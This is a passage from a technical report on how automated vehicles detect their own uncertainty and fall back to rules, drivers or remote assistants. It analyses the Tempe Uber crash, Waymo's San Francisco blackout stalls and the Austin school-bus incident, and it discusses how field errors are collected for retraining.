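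- **Voter.** This component excludes a model that disagrees with the majority and passes the other models' results on for combination into one list.
- **Anomaly monitor.** A neural network looks for parts of the camera image that are unlike the training data. These can be unknown objects or known ones behaving strangely, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie.
- **Fallback path.** When the anomaly monitor raises a flag, a switch replaces the AI models with fixed rules. The rules group nearby lidar points and fit simple shapes to them, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
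- **Data recorder.** A flag from either monitor starts a recording of the sensor data and the models' outputs, which developers can use for retraining.

The two monitors lead to different responses because they suggest different problems. If one model disagrees with the others, the vehicle can continue without it. If the whole scene is unfamiliar, all the models may be wrong in the same way, so a vote among them would not help much. The fallback path would probably classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian too, but it could still detect that something solid is there.

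Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately in a parking lot with a Volkswagen ID.3. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised a flag and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

The test used only two models, so it could not show how the voter works. When two models disagree, neither has a majority. With three models, the voter could have excluded one and let the vehicle continue.

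In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the vehicle made an emergency stop, and the recorder saved the scene. After retraining on that recording, the perception model recognised the person in a second run, and the monitor no longer raised a flag. This shows that the model had learned this scene, but not that it would recognise other people lying on other roads. Without a flag from the monitor, stopping for the person would depend on the ordinary driving software.

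These tests were qualitative and did not measure rates of missed faults or false alarms. Both alarms led to an emergency stop, the most severe response in the table. Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback path, so there is evidence that the two alarms work in a few staged scenes, but no test of whether the vehicle can keep driving safely after an alarm.

### The Tempe crash

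A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a vehicle's software does not act on signs of uncertainty in its own output. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental ADS and one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's log.

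| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
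| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was steadily crossing the road. It assumed she was travelling along the lane when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, and that she was not moving when it classified her as "other".

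When the software finally predicted a collision, another design decision delayed the response. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking, the software waited one second before responding while it checked the hazard and looked for an alternative path. The operator could take over during this time, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

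The vehicle had access to the changing classifications and could have detected the changes without labels or extra forward passes. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 metres from the point of collision, based on the speeds in the log. Stopping within Uber's normal braking limits would have taken about 42 metres. A rule that kept the object's past positions and slowed the vehicle when the class kept changing could have acted in time. Engineers would first have had to check recordings to see how often harmless objects also changed class.

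The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. It also named Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, after the operator had looked up.

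The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a simpler, separate system could have helped.

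NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes Uber's changes after the crash. The software now kept an object's past positions when its class changed, no longer suppressed braking, and braked even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Uber's simulation with the crash data, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The software also included other improvements, so the simulation does not show how much each change helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 miles an hour.

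### When stopping is not safe

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. A vehicle that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and one that stops in an intersection blocks crossing traffic. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not give the causes of these collisions, so they cannot be attributed to unnecessary braking.

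A vehicle can also be too cautious. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* that a network whose confidence is always low would keep the vehicle in fallback mode.

Letting the driving software plan again can avoid unnecessary stops. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), a separate safety layer looks for obstacles that the AI has missed, using lidar and rules that engineers can verify. If a missed obstacle could cause a collision, the layer takes over and abandons the trip. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, consider this full stop too conservative. In their version, the safety layer first sends the obstacle's position to the driving software and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe.

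Their second change makes the response depend on the obstacle's position. The vehicle brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. This requires correct lane detection, which comes from the AI that the safety layer is supposed to check. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. But both use the same sensors, so glare or fog could affect both, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles do not move towards the vehicle's path, so it would not cover the woman in Tempe.

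The safety layer can also limit the vehicle's speed in advance. Its lidar method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height *y* satisfies

$$y \geq kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres. An obstacle 0.7 metres tall is then detectable at 30 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at 10. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle could drive at about 62 kilometres an hour and still stop for the first, but at only 33 for the second. Engineers therefore have to decide the smallest obstacle the guarantee should cover.

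A vehicle can also prepare for a hazard before it knows whether the hazard is real. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call this proactive planning, as opposed to reacting once a fault or hazard is clear. When a van hides part of a crossing, for example, the software can plan to slow gently at first, then continue if the crossing is clear or stop if someone steps out. Neither outcome needs hard braking, so a false alarm causes little disruption.

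This works for what Zheng and colleagues call "known unknowns", hazards such as the hidden pedestrian that engineers know about but cannot predict the timing of. In their review, they find that methods for unfamiliar objects and scenes rely mostly on tests instead of formal guarantees. A planner could prepare for a scooter rider who might turn into the road, but only if the perception system identifies the rider correctly or at least marks the rider as uncertain.

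## Asking a driver or remote assistant for help

If a vehicle has slowed down or stopped and its software still cannot work out how to continue, it can ask a driver on board or a remote assistant for help. Engineers have to plan for this person much as they would for a sensor, because the answer takes time and is sometimes wrong, and one person can help only a limited number of vehicles.

### Handing over to the driver

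A takeover request is a signal, usually a sound and a message, for the driver to start driving again. Such requests come from SAE Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions but rely on a person as the fallback. The driver may have been looking away from the road, and needs time to look up, understand the situation and act.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers needed to take control from the automation in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. There was no imminent danger, so the drivers could take over when they felt ready. They drove both with and without a second task.

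| Condition | Median time | Range | Distance travelled in the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring the automation | 4.6 s | 2.0 to 25.8 s | 143 m |
| Doing a second task | 6.1 s | 3.2 to 21.0 s | 190 m |

The range matters more than the median for safety, because the vehicle must cope with even its slowest driver. Except in a severe failure, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond before the vehicle begins to stop by itself. Some drivers in this experiment would have needed longer.

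Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily better. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds decided more quickly, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies and also found shorter take-over times in urgent situations, and longer ones when drivers were holding a phone or tablet.

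Even a fast driver is too slow to prevent a collision at short range in the hypothetical vehicle. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle has 1.0 seconds before it must brake for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and it travels 64 metres in 4.6 seconds. A takeover request therefore suits problems that the software can predict well in advance, such as heavy rain ahead or the end of the ODD.

### Showing the driver how uncertain the system is

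A display can prepare the driver before the car asks for help. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. In their simulator, 59 Swedish drivers travelled through snow in an automated car. One group saw a continuous indication of how well the car could still drive itself, and the other did not.

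The drivers with the display took over faster on average when they had to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which Helldin and colleagues regard as an improvement because the car was unreliable in snow.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) found a different effect on trust in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. In a simulator, some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger time to collision than drivers without the symbol, and they understood better that the system could fail. But they also gave the system higher trust ratings. Drivers may trust an imperfect system more if it warns them about its limits, so engineers should judge a display by whether people take over at the right moments, not by average trust.

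In both experiments, the researchers controlled when the display showed uncertainty. A real display depends on the vehicle's own estimate, which raises false alarms and misses some failures. When it misses a failure, a driver who has learned to look away until the display changes might be worse off than one without a display.

### How remote assistance works

A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so its requests go to a remote assistant. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Aurora's answers are part of a set of letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Together, the letters describe roughly the following process:

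1. The driving software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request. Waymo's vehicles may do so even when the software could continue confidently. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with the request.
2. The software keeps control while it waits. Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly at this stage.
3. The request goes to a free assistant. Waymo assigns it only to agents with a certificate for that type of request.
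4. The assistant looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras, then answers a question, approves the plan or suggests a path.
5. The software compares the answer with current sensor data, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to the pool. If the vehicle is still stuck, the company may send someone to it.

In an example of the fifth step from Waymo's letter, a vehicle waited to follow a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way, then continued when the road was clear. Waymo also says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

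Some companies also let people move a vehicle remotely. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

The internal triggers for requests are not public. Waymo has disclosed some situations that prompt requests, such as blocked paths and dark traffic signals, but treats its system's specific boundaries as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many requests come from an uncertainty score crossing a threshold and how many from a fixed rule for a certain kind of scene. They also can't check whether the thresholds are sensible.

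### How long an answer takes

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way latency was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. About half of the agents were in the Philippines.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares these figures with those of the other companies. A dash in the table means that report gives no figure.

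| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers the higher latency figures a safety risk, especially when Waymo's agents are abroad. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

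Latency is only a small part of the delay. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds". If the total were 10 seconds, using an agent in the United States instead of one abroad would save 0.2 seconds. A vehicle still moving at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 139 metres in those 10 seconds, so it has to avoid collisions by itself wherever the agent is, as Waymo says in its letter.

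How often vehicles need help matters more, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the number a trade secret, though it said that requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. This shows that the vehicles' problems have changed, but not whether the vehicles need help less often.

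### What 70 agents can handle

Without the companies' data, an assessor can still estimate what a team could handle. Assume that each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. The number of requests that 70 agents can answer in an hour is

$$\frac{70 \times 3600}{30} = 8400$$

For a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, this is 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour, or one every 21 minutes. Waymo's vehicles drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour across the fleet, so the agents could answer roughly one request for every 3 miles of driving.

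That would be enough for rare questions but not for a sensitive alarm. The monitor with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate, from the section on alarm thresholds, gave 36 false alarms an hour. If every vehicle in the fleet sent each of these to a person, the number of agents constantly at work would be

$$\frac{3000 \times 36 \times 30}{3600} = 900$$

This is about 13 times the number on duty. Even at 10 seconds per request, it would take 300 agents. To stay within 2.8 requests an hour, the vehicles would have to handle 92 per cent of the alarms themselves.

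Vehicles' waiting time rises suddenly as the agents approach capacity. The table is based on the assumptions that requests arrive at random and that answer times vary around an average of 30 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Wait for a free agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7,560 | 90% | About 1 second on average |
| 8,230 | 98% | About 17 seconds on average |
| 10,000 | 119% | About 11 minutes after one hour, and rising |

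In the last row, 1,600 more requests arrive each hour than the agents can answer, and the agents need 11 minutes to clear 1,600 requests. A company could therefore answer requests quickly every day until something causes many vehicles to ask at once. It is reasonable to assume that requests arrive at random when they concern double-parked vans on different streets, but not when the same event affects a whole city.

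### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

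The timeline combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals fail; Waymo's vehicles cross without notable problems |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
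| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers take longer |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo vehicle blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a vehicle blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles |

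The requests formed a backlog. Vehicles added to the congestion while they waited for answers, some at the intersections they needed help with. Fortune describes some vehicles stopping in the middle of intersections, where other cars had to swerve around them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and from which, by the regulator's definition, they "could not proceed" without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to move the vehicle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks. Waymo knew of two more vehicles that first responders had moved, but the city's records show at least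 four such incidents.

Waymo at first declined to disclose how many vehicles stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covers the January hearing, where Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" of vehicles obstructing first responders. The company published the totals three weeks later, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

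### Why the backlog formed

The number of agents alone does not explain the delays. Waymo says its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if the vehicles had sent a request at every signal, 70 agents spending 30 seconds on each request could have answered 7,000 requests in 50 minutes. Either far fewer agents were available for these requests, each request took much longer, or vehicles sent several requests at the same signal. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this, and its count of 70 agents is from February, not the day of the power cut.

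Another possible cause, Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that companies lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have had to free certain vehicles first. An agent who answered requests in the order they arrived could end up helping a vehicle that had nowhere to go.

Requests surged only after the signals had been failing for five hours, a delay that also needs explaining. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's product director for driving behaviour, told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout in the evening and the system's caution at fully dark signals had together caused the difficulty. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day. An unlit traffic light is harder to see at night, so darkness may have made the software less certain, but Waymo has not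 named it as a cause.

The vehicles also did not handle slow answers well. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if an assistant does not respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar response to a poor or lost connection, but during the power cut its vehicles seem to have been connected, with no assistant free to answer. Engineers can set a time limit, after which the vehicle pulls over while it still can.

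Smith argues that a vehicle should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition if it is waiting in an active lane where a human driver would not wait. SAE's definition allows such a stop to count, and Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard. A system that needs a person to get it out of such a position would then arguably be Level 3 instead of Level 4, because a Level 4 vehicle must manage without a driver to take over.

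### What changed after the power cut

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. With this alert, the requests serve as an online measure for the whole fleet and can reveal a problem in one part of a city within minutes. Staff can also mark an area as having no power. In such an outage, Jain said, vehicles "don't even need to reach out" to an agent at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

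This removes the queue by dropping the human check, so safety at dark signals now depends more on the software. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them an agent had confirmed, so we cannot tell from them how well the vehicles manage without confirmation.

The power cut also overloaded the staff of Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A California law required that, from July 2026, companies let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

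If neither group can help in time, someone nearby has to step in. After a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance until a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### The school bus in Austin

In the second case, an agent answered in time but gave the wrong answer, according to the NTSB's preliminary report from March 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*.

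At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that fold out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

An empty Waymo vehicle was approaching the bus from the opposite direction, on a road without a central divider, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo vehicle's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

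The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It opened its investigation in January, and the work could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began checking whether an earlier recall had corrected how Waymo vehicles behave near school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Neither inquiry has yet explained the agent's answer.

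Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated images, and whether the agent held a US driving licence. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the US. Waymo's median latency to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and the senator was concerned about the licences of agents in the Philippines. The agent may also have misread the image, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. The preliminary report does not describe what the agent could see.

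### Can the vehicle refuse a wrong answer?

In response to concerns about remote assistance, Waymo says its agents only give advice, which the vehicle's software can use or reject. It adds in its letter that the software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. Markey's office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt such assurances, because the vehicle followed unsafe advice.

The two are compatible, but the case shows that the software's ability to reject a suggestion can give little protection. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the sensors detect the cyclist and the software can reject the suggestion. In Austin, the software had asked about something it could not determine itself. The lane beside the bus may have been clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop, even though a child might step out later.

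The software therefore needs to treat an agent's answer as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that the bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After the answer "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.98} \approx 0.075$$

If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the vehicle should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading is above 1 per cent. At 7.5 per cent, it should wait and ask a second agent. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.2 per cent, provided the two agents make their mistakes independently. They may make the same mistake if both see the same unclear image, so the second agent should get another camera view or a few more seconds of video.

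These percentages are invented. Waymo's letter says the company measures how often agents are correct and immediately withdraws the certificate of an agent who makes a mistake, but it gives no error rate. An assessor would need that rate for each type of question, because an agent who is nearly always right about blocked lanes may be less reliable about the lights on a distant bus. Double-checking also reduces capacity. If 5 per cent of requests needed a second answer, 70 agents could handle about 8,000 requests an hour instead of 8,400. This small loss of capacity is worth accepting if engineers reserve the second check for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone.

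## Sending cases from the road back for analysis

A remote assistant's answer gets one vehicle through one situation. To stop other vehicles from making the same mistake, developers need a recording of what happened, time to find the cause, and a tested software change. They use online measures to choose what to record and offline measures to check whether the change worked.

### The loop and its losses

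The table follows 1,000 errors of one kind, such as scooter riders classified as pedestrians, from the road to a new release. The numbers are invented.

| Step | What happens | What can get lost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule in the vehicle marks a moment as worth keeping | Errors with high confidence | 400 |
| Recording | The vehicle saves data from before and after the trigger | The start of the event, if the memory is too small | 360 |
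| Upload | The vehicle sends the recording to the developers | Fine detail, through compression; recordings deleted to make room | 270 |
| Selection | Software picks the recordings that people will examine | Cases that rank low | 90 |
| Human analysis | People label the objects and look for the cause | Cases with a wrong label or a wrong diagnosis | 81 |
| Retraining or redesign | Engineers change the model or other software | Performance on cases that used to work | – |
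| Renewed testing | Engineers test the new version | Failures that the tests do not cover | – |
| Release | Vehicles receive the update | Time, while the old version keeps driving | – |

If the company hired enough people to examine all 270 uploaded cases, about 243 of the cases would reach the engineers with a correct diagnosis. But no amount of hiring would recover the 600 errors that set off no trigger.

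The vehicle has to keep the last few seconds of data in memory at all times, because the cause of an error often comes before the alarm. In the Connected Dependability Cage, the recorder starts when a monitor raises an alarm. Its test vehicle produced 33.3 gigabytes of data per kilometre, so ten seconds of driving at 50 kilometres an hour takes up about 4.6 gigabytes.

False alarms also use up storage. Suppose every alarm saves 20 seconds of data. A monitor with 36 separate false alarms an hour would save 12 minutes of each hour's driving, or about 330 gigabytes, none of it showing a real failure. A fleet of 3,000 such vehicles would produce 108,000 recordings an hour. If a person needed one minute to review each, 1,800 people would have to be working at any moment, so software has to make the first selection.

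### Selecting images by uncertainty

In active learning, the current model helps choose which images people should label next:

1. Engineers train a detector on the images that already have labels.
2. The detector processes unlabelled recordings, and software gives each image an uncertainty score.
3. People label the images with the highest scores.
4. Engineers retrain the detector with the new labels and repeat the process.

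The choice of score affects which cases are selected first. In the earlier example, the blurred shape at dusk and the person in a rare costume had the same predictive entropy, so entropy would rank them equally. Mutual information would rank the person in the costume higher, and labeling that case is more likely to help the model.

The highest scores may also come from the same few seconds of video. If the camera sees someone in a costume crossing the road for ten seconds, the vehicle records 100 similar images, and all of them may rank near the top. Engineers can avoid this by taking only one or two images from each encounter.

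More labelled images usually improve a detector, however people choose them. A fair test of active learning therefore compares it with choosing the same number of images at random.

### Corner cases in instance segmentation

*Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues, 2024) tested selection by uncertainty on street images. Instance segmentation gives each object a class, a box and a mask marking its exact pixels. The paper defines a corner case as an object that the network finds but gives the wrong class or a poorly placed box.

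Their network ran 10 or 100 times on each image with dropout. Software grouped the results that belonged to the same object and calculated how much they varied. The criteria include:

- the average and spread of the scores for the two most likely classes;
- the spread of each edge of the box, relative to the box's size;
- the spread of the mask's area;
- the mismatch between the average box and a box drawn around the average mask.

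The last criterion compares two outputs of the same network, the box and the mask. If the box covers a whole truck but the mask covers only the cab, at least one is wrong.

A classifier then used all the criteria to sort each detection into one of five categories. It needed labelled images only for training. The table shows the true categories for 14,884 test images from NuImages, a public set of street images, with ten passes per image. Overlap is again a share of the total area that the predicted and labelled boxes cover.

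| Category | Number |
|---|---|
| Right class, overlap above 50% | 100,309 |
| Corner case: right class, overlap 10 to 50% | 9,800 |
| Corner case: wrong class, overlap above 50% | 4,373 |
| Corner case: wrong class, overlap 10 to 50% | 3,050 |
| False detection, no matching object | 63,025 |
| Missed object, no detection to classify | 18,542 |

The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many cases of each category a classifier finds with how often it is right. The best classifier had the most trouble telling badly placed boxes from false detections.

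For the retraining test, Heidecker and colleagues divided the NuImages training images into four equal parts. They trained the network on the first part and ran it on the second, then added every image with at least one suspected corner case to the training data. They repeated this with the third and fourth parts. The final network performed better than one trained on all the images, although it had used about 6,000 (roughly 10 per cent) fewer.

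The selection was not very strict. If 6,000 images are 10 per cent of the total, there were about 60,000, and the network kept about 87 per cent of the 45,000 it examined for corner cases. Heidecker and colleagues suggest requiring two or more corner cases per image, which might save 30 per cent or more, but did not test this.

The study also did not compare its method with random selection, so the test does not show how much of the result came from the criteria. A network trained on a random 90 per cent of the images might have done almost as well. The study leaves open whether the improvement is statistically consistent. It gives an engineer with a limited labelling budget a reason to try the method, with a randomly selected set of the same size as a control.

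### Errors that set off no trigger

The network missed 18,542 of the 136,074 labelled objects in the test images, more than the 17,223 corner cases of all three kinds combined. A missed object has no score or box, so the criteria cannot flag it. With 100 passes instead of ten, the network still missed 14,765 objects and made about 13,400 more false detections.

Confident errors are just as hard to select, because all the passes agree on them. Retraining only on uncertain cases could therefore improve detection of blurred or half-hidden pedestrians but leave the detector's error with scooter riders unchanged.

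Random samples can reveal such errors because they do not depend on the detector's confidence. If an error affects a share *p* of all images, the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs in one of every 10,000 images, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one instance. At one minute per image, labelling the sample takes 500 hours. For an error in one of every 10 million images, the same chance would require 500,000 hours of labelling, so random samples are practical only for fairly common errors.

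People outside the company may notice rarer errors. The city of Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo vehicles between July 2024 and March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). These reports depend on what people can see. Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports of robotaxis passing school buses came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record illegal passing, while in Atlanta someone had to see it happen.

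Crash reports are a third source. In January 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites a single mandatory crash report as the reason for the investigation. But crash reports come too late to prevent the crashes they describe, and they omit dangerous behaviour that happened not to cause a collision.

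Outside reports can also show how many failures the company's own triggers miss. Suppose bus cameras record 20 illegal passes, and the vehicles' triggers had flagged 12 of them. The triggers' coverage is then about 60 per cent. If the triggers flagged 30 passes in the same area and period, the estimated total is

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

This assumes the cameras and the triggers find events independently. If both mainly catch the most obvious events, coverage is lower than estimated and the total number of events is higher.

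To make such an estimate, investigators need to know who first found each event. In the investigation of the struck child, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident and, if there was no complaint, which internal process had found it. Developers could record the same information for every failure from the start.

### The school bus recall

Outside reports and Waymo's own monitoring contributed to the December 2025 recall. The timeline combines Waymo's official filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), with other records and news reports.

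| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to November 2025 | Atlanta's public schools count six cases of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses |
| September | An Atlanta television station broadcasts a video of one; Waymo widely deploys its software release of 20 August |
| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring identifies a vehicle that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove on too early |
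| October | Waymo's engineers find a cause while analysing a rise in such events |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix in all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo vehicles again pass stopped school buses in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA begins checking whether the fix was adequate |

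NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, not from Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) identifies the Atlanta video. Waymo's monitoring had found the 22 September event, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault.

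According to the filing, the software recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it, but could then drive on. Waymo's software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, it could determine that a vehicle waiting for a bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the vehicle drive on to clear the way. The filing does not mention confidence scores, but a monitor that watched only the detection of the bus would probably have raised no alarm, because the software had detected it.

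The filing also shows how a new release can cause a failure. The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the behaviour appeared only when another part of the software changed. Tests of the new prediction method alone might have shown an improvement.

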